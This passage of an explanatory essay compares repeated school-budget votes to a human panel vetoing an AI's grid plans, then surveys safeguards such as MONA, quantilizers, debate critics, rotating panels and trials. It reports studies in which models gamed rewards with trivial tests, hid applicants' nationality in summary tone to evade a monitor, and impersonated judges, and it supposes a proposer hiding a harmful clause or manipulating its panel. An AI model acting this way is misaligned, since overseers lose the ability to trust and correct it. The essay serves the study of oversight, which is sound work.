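Voters at a second vote know what another defeat would mean. News 12 (2026) reported that officials in one district said a second defeat could have ended sports and after-school programmes. Campaigning also increases between the votes. Belmont, writing for a teachers' union that campaigned for the budgets, describes phone calls, mailings and door-to-door visits, and says turnout in Ogdensburg doubled. The results don't show how much of the change came from concessions, from fear of the contingency budget, or from a different set of voters.

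The limit puts pressure on the districts too. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that a contingency budget becomes the base for the next year's proposal, so a district that loses twice may take years to recover. That may help explain why, as Newsday reported, the South Country district cut nearly $6 million from a $151 million budget and reduced its proposed tax increase from 13.45% to 5.52% before its second vote in 2026. An AI system that lost nothing if the panel kept the old grid would have no such reason to compromise, so only the panel would be under pressure.

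The Maine Legislature's *Budget validation referendum* requires a regional school district to hold as many votes as it takes for voters to approve a budget. If they haven't approved one by 1 July, the latest budget they voted on takes effect until they do, even if they rejected it, under the Maine Legislature's *Failure to pass budget*.

Voters around Guilford, Maine, rejected four budgets in 2025 before approving a fifth by 773 votes to 735, the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported. After the first rejection, the district cut about $221,000 from a budget of $9.75 million. After the next three, it cut only about $39,000 more in total, and one of the later budgets was identical to the one before it. The last vote was held on the day of the state election, with more than twice the previous turnout. A limit of two votes would have deprived these voters of only small further cuts, though it might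 have left the district without an approved budget.

Turnout may matter as much as the proposal. In 2026, several districts in northern Maine that had rejected budgets a year earlier approved new ones, some with larger tax increases. The County's *County voters rejected 4 school budgets last year. They reversed course Tuesday* (2026) quotes a political scientist who suggested turnout as a possible reason, since it had almost doubled because of contested primary elections. The grid panel has the same nine members at each vote, so its proposer could not benefit in this way unless the membership changed.

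A bill in the Maine Legislature, *An Act To Change the Procedure When a Maine School Administrative District* (2005), would have allowed one resubmission and then restored the previous year's budget. The education committee recommended against it, and the bill died that April. At the final vote, voters would have had a more tolerable alternative than a New York contingency budget, which would have made their veto more useful.

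A limit also has to be enforced once the proposer reaches it. Yudkowsky himself conceded that, after three failures, it might be better to carry on than to "give up and let humanity perish". A panel facing regular blackouts would probably allow a fourth grid plan for a similar reason. If the proposer expects that, it has little reason to treat its third attempt as its last.

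## What other safeguards keep approval tied to quality?

A cap on submissions does little to prevent private rehearsal or catch flaws that every panel misses. Other safeguards change the proposer's goal, narrow its search, help the panel judge proposals, or let the panel withdraw its approval later.

### Aiming at considered approval

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed AI systems that would do what their overseer approves of instead of pursuing their own goals. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that its human operator would rate highest "upon reflection". *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes the hope that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to.

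An approval-directed proposer seeks the approval that panel members would give after careful thought, rather than the approval they actually give, so it aims at something close to quality. If the panel members thought carefully about a contract that ties every transformer to one factory, they would object to it. The proposer would therefore drop the contract, even if it knew that nobody would read page 900.

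Developers can't observe what people would think on reflection, so they can only train a system on the ratings people actually give, which measure approvability. If "on reflection" means after a month of talking to the proposer, the proposer can gain by changing how the panel thinks, as in Yudkowsky's user maximisation. If it means what the panel would have thought without that contact, the incentive disappears, but developers have to estimate an opinion that nobody has held.

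### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over a whole task, so the system may learn to do something now because it makes a later reward easier to get. Under MONA, the system learns only from the reward for its current step:

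reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so they were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. MONA used the same rewards, but the model trained with it had a lower measured reward and wrote much better programs.

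In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to lend. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but questioned those of an English teacher with the same income and expenses. A monitor meant to penalise references to nationality almost never penalised the summaries. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

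MONA also worked in a simple simulated world where an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. All three tasks were small, and Farquhar and colleagues designed them to provoke this kind of cheating.

Resubmission also takes several steps, so the method could help with the grid. A proposer trained to win eventual approval might first submit an outrageous plan to make the next one look moderate, or vary small details to learn how members vote. If developers treated each submission as a separate step, a later approval would not increase the reward for an earlier submission, and training would no longer encourage these tactics.

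A MONA agent would still have an incentive to influence the judge within each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current approval, but not its future rewards. They note that it could still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. An AI needs only one submission to hide the transformer contract on page 900 or to write a misleading summary.

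Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step tricks are often easier to detect, and recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. A thousand-page national grid plan is probably too big a step. Dividing it would make each vote easier, but the panel might never judge the grid as a whole.

MONA removes an incentive that comes from training, but a system may have acquired other aims elsewhere. It also rules out some brilliant ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be excellent. An overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. This drawback may matter less under a veto, since even without MONA a panel would often reject a brilliant plan it couldn't understand.

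### Choosing at random among promising plans

A different approach limits how hard the proposer searches. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those experienced engineers might draw up. It ranks them by how good they seem and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the engineers. As *q* shrinks, it behaves more like a system that always takes the top-ranked plan.

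Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let *γ*(*x*) be the probability that the engineers would produce plan *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be the harm that the ranking overlooks, which is never negative. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer picks each of them with probability *γ*(*x*)/*q*. It never picks any others. Therefore

expected harm = Σ (over top plans) *γ*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*q* ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ (over all plans) *γ*(*x*)*c*(*x*)

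The inequality holds because adding the remaining plans can't reduce the total harm. If ordinary grid plans cause $20 million of overlooked harm on average, plans from the top 10% cause at most $200 million on average, and plans from the top 1% cause at most $2 billion.

These limits allow for the worst case, in which all the harmful plans rank near the top. Ranking by approval can come close to this worst case. The table shows results for the earlier model, where one plan in a thousand contains a trick.

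| Plans the quantilizer chooses from | Chance that its choice contains a trick | Average quality of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | Over 99% | 0.02 |

Some selection helps a lot, but too much removes the benefit. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved a related result about generating *n* answers and keeping the one that scores highest on an imperfect measure. Under their assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a best value of *n*. Their method for finding that value needs examples of known quality, so a grid panel would need a good collection of old plans with known results.

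*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also argues for limiting capability. Under the conditions it sets out, a very capable agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, but an agent with the right amount of capability produces valuable results. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted, so it would need considerable skill to do serious damage. The paper's result is less directly relevant to a panel that revises its standards between votes.

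A blind proposer facing a veto is already much like a quantilizer, because it draws plans at random and the panel accepts only some of them. The grid panel accepts 22%, so no plan can be more than about 4.5 times (1/0.22) as likely to take effect as it was to be drawn. The average harm from the plan that finally passes is therefore at most 4.5 times the average across all the plans the proposer draws from, however many attempts it takes. This limit isn't guaranteed if the proposer submits the best of a million private drafts.

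The guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary plans. If they come from an AI system trained to win approval, many may already rely on tricks. If they come from engineers who have never solved the problem, even the top 1% may be poor.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repeated choices can weaken the bound because the factors multiply. Suppose three regional plans are harmful only in combination, and a quantilizer picks each from its top 10%. The harmful combination could then be up to 1,000 (10³) times as likely as it would be among ordinary plans.

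### Adding a critic

Page 900 of a plan would be less of a problem if a critic had read it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker AI system judges between them. The proposal rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. For the grid, a second system could criticise each plan before the panel votes.

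Some evidence suggests that debate helps people judge claims more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar area of science or technology. After people read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% to 48.8%). Because the debate group started lower, the gap of about nine points between the groups' final scores may be a fairer measure of the benefit than the debate group's sixteen-point gain. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

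Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Judges can also be swayed by how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average may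 overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, with debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

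*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences, based on tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rejection of right ones. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

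Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The grid panel might therefore need only one critical report on each plan. If the report cut the panel's acceptance of bad plans from 5% to 2.5% without affecting its acceptance of good ones, the share of approved plans that were good would rise from 82% to 90%.

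Training a proposer to get the judge's approval is a harder test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. The judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell.

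When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alongside the proposer, this behaviour disappeared. The proposer's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy did not fall after its peak. This stability would matter for plans whose true quality is unknown, because developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

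However, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. Those limits also left less room to explain a subtle fault. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. A similar critic could lead the grid panel to reject good plans. If the proposer and critic came from the same model, both might overlook the same winter storm.

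### Fresh panels and a record of rejections

The same nine people may get tired of rejecting plans, and the proposer gets to know them. A new panel for each attempt would help with both problems. If a lottery chose the members after the proposer submitted its plan, the proposer could still exploit errors that most people make, but it could no longer tailor its arguments to nine particular people.

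However, each new panel gives a bad plan another independent chance to pass. If one panel in twenty always misses a certain flaw, a plan with that flaw has a 5% chance of passing no matter how often the same panel votes on it, but a 40% chance if it goes to ten different panels.

The country could require each plan to pass two new panels. If their errors were independent, a bad plan would have about a 2.5% chance of passing within ten attempts. A good plan would have an 81% chance of passing on a given attempt, down from 90% with one panel.

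Choosing people with different backgrounds may help more than enlarging the panel. When Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, seven judges did no better than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical models. In three-member panels of identical models, 26% of outvoted judges with the right answer abandoned it, while 18% of those with the wrong answer corrected it.

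New members also lack the old panel's experience, so each panel should receive a full record of the earlier plans, the objections to them and the changes since. The organisers can withhold the objections from the proposer to give it less to exploit.

A record would also help the panel decide how strict to be. In the earlier example, ten rejections lowered the chance that an approval was right from 80% to 69%. To get back to 80%, the panel would have to accept about 2.6% of bad plans instead of 5%. If its impressions followed the bell curves assumed earlier, it would then accept 84% of good plans instead of 90%.

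There seems to be little direct evidence on how panels would use such a record. Members might dismiss a good plan because others had rejected the last one, much as reviewers gave lower scores to papers they believed another venue had rejected. To check for this, members could vote before and after reading the record, with only the later vote binding.

The record should also include how many drafts the proposer wrote and how it chose among them. Otherwise, a plan chosen from a million private drafts would look like a first attempt.

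### Making approval provisional

The panel could approve the new grid for one region, keep the old lines in place, and vote on the rest of the country after two years. Such a trial could reveal flaws that no panel would have noticed. If trials exposed four in five bad plans and never failed a good one, about 96% of the surviving plans would be good, compared with 82% without a trial.

Trials are much less useful for rare events. If a severe ice storm hits the region one year in twenty, a two-year trial has about a 10% chance of including one. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of failure is below 5%, the panel would need 59 years without a failure.

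Some flaws appear only at full scale. One region that depends on a transformer factory can borrow spares from its neighbours, but if every region depends on the same factory, none has spares to lend. A strategic proposer could also make the trial region perform better than the rest of the country would, for example by assigning it the best repair crews.

The panel can learn more from a trial if the proposer has to make forecasts first. *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973) points out that people can score numerical probabilities against events, and that they focus attention on things that can later be confirmed. For example, the proposer might give a 90% chance that outages in the trial region will average less than two hours a year.

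A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.33. A proposer optimized for a low score therefore does best by stating its actual estimate.

A proposer that cares more about getting one enormous plan approved than about its forecasting score may accept a bad score. It would also prefer to forecast things its plan does well, so the panel should choose the questions. A few results are weak evidence of honesty, since even a good forecaster will sometimes give a high probability to something that doesn't happen. Scores are most useful when a proposer has made many forecasts and wants the panel to trust it again.

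Using outcomes in this way can conflict with MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions another model made from the summaries, the hidden signals about nationality came back. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might spot the signals and predict a high reward without recognising that the behaviour was unwanted.

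Similarly, a proposer trained on the trial's results could learn to make the region record fewer outages. The panel can still use the results to decide whether to continue, as long as developers don't use them to train the proposer. A company that kept only the proposers with the best results would still be selecting for those results, though less directly.

Approval could also expire after five years unless a panel renewed it. Members would then know what the grid was like to live with, which should help them catch plans that people like at first and later regret. But the panel has a real choice only if the country can still go back. If contractors have already removed the old lines, the panel will be in much the same position as school voters whose only alternative is no school. Keeping the old grid working until the review would avoid this but could cost a lot.

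Trials and reviews can't catch harm that appears after they end. If a bad plan uses insulation that fails after fifteen years, it will finish a five-year trial with the same clean record as a good plan. Trials and reviews also can't undo a permanent change, such as releasing an organism that spreads by itself or handing the grid to a system that can stop people from switching it off. For plans like these, the panel has to find the flaw before it first approves them.
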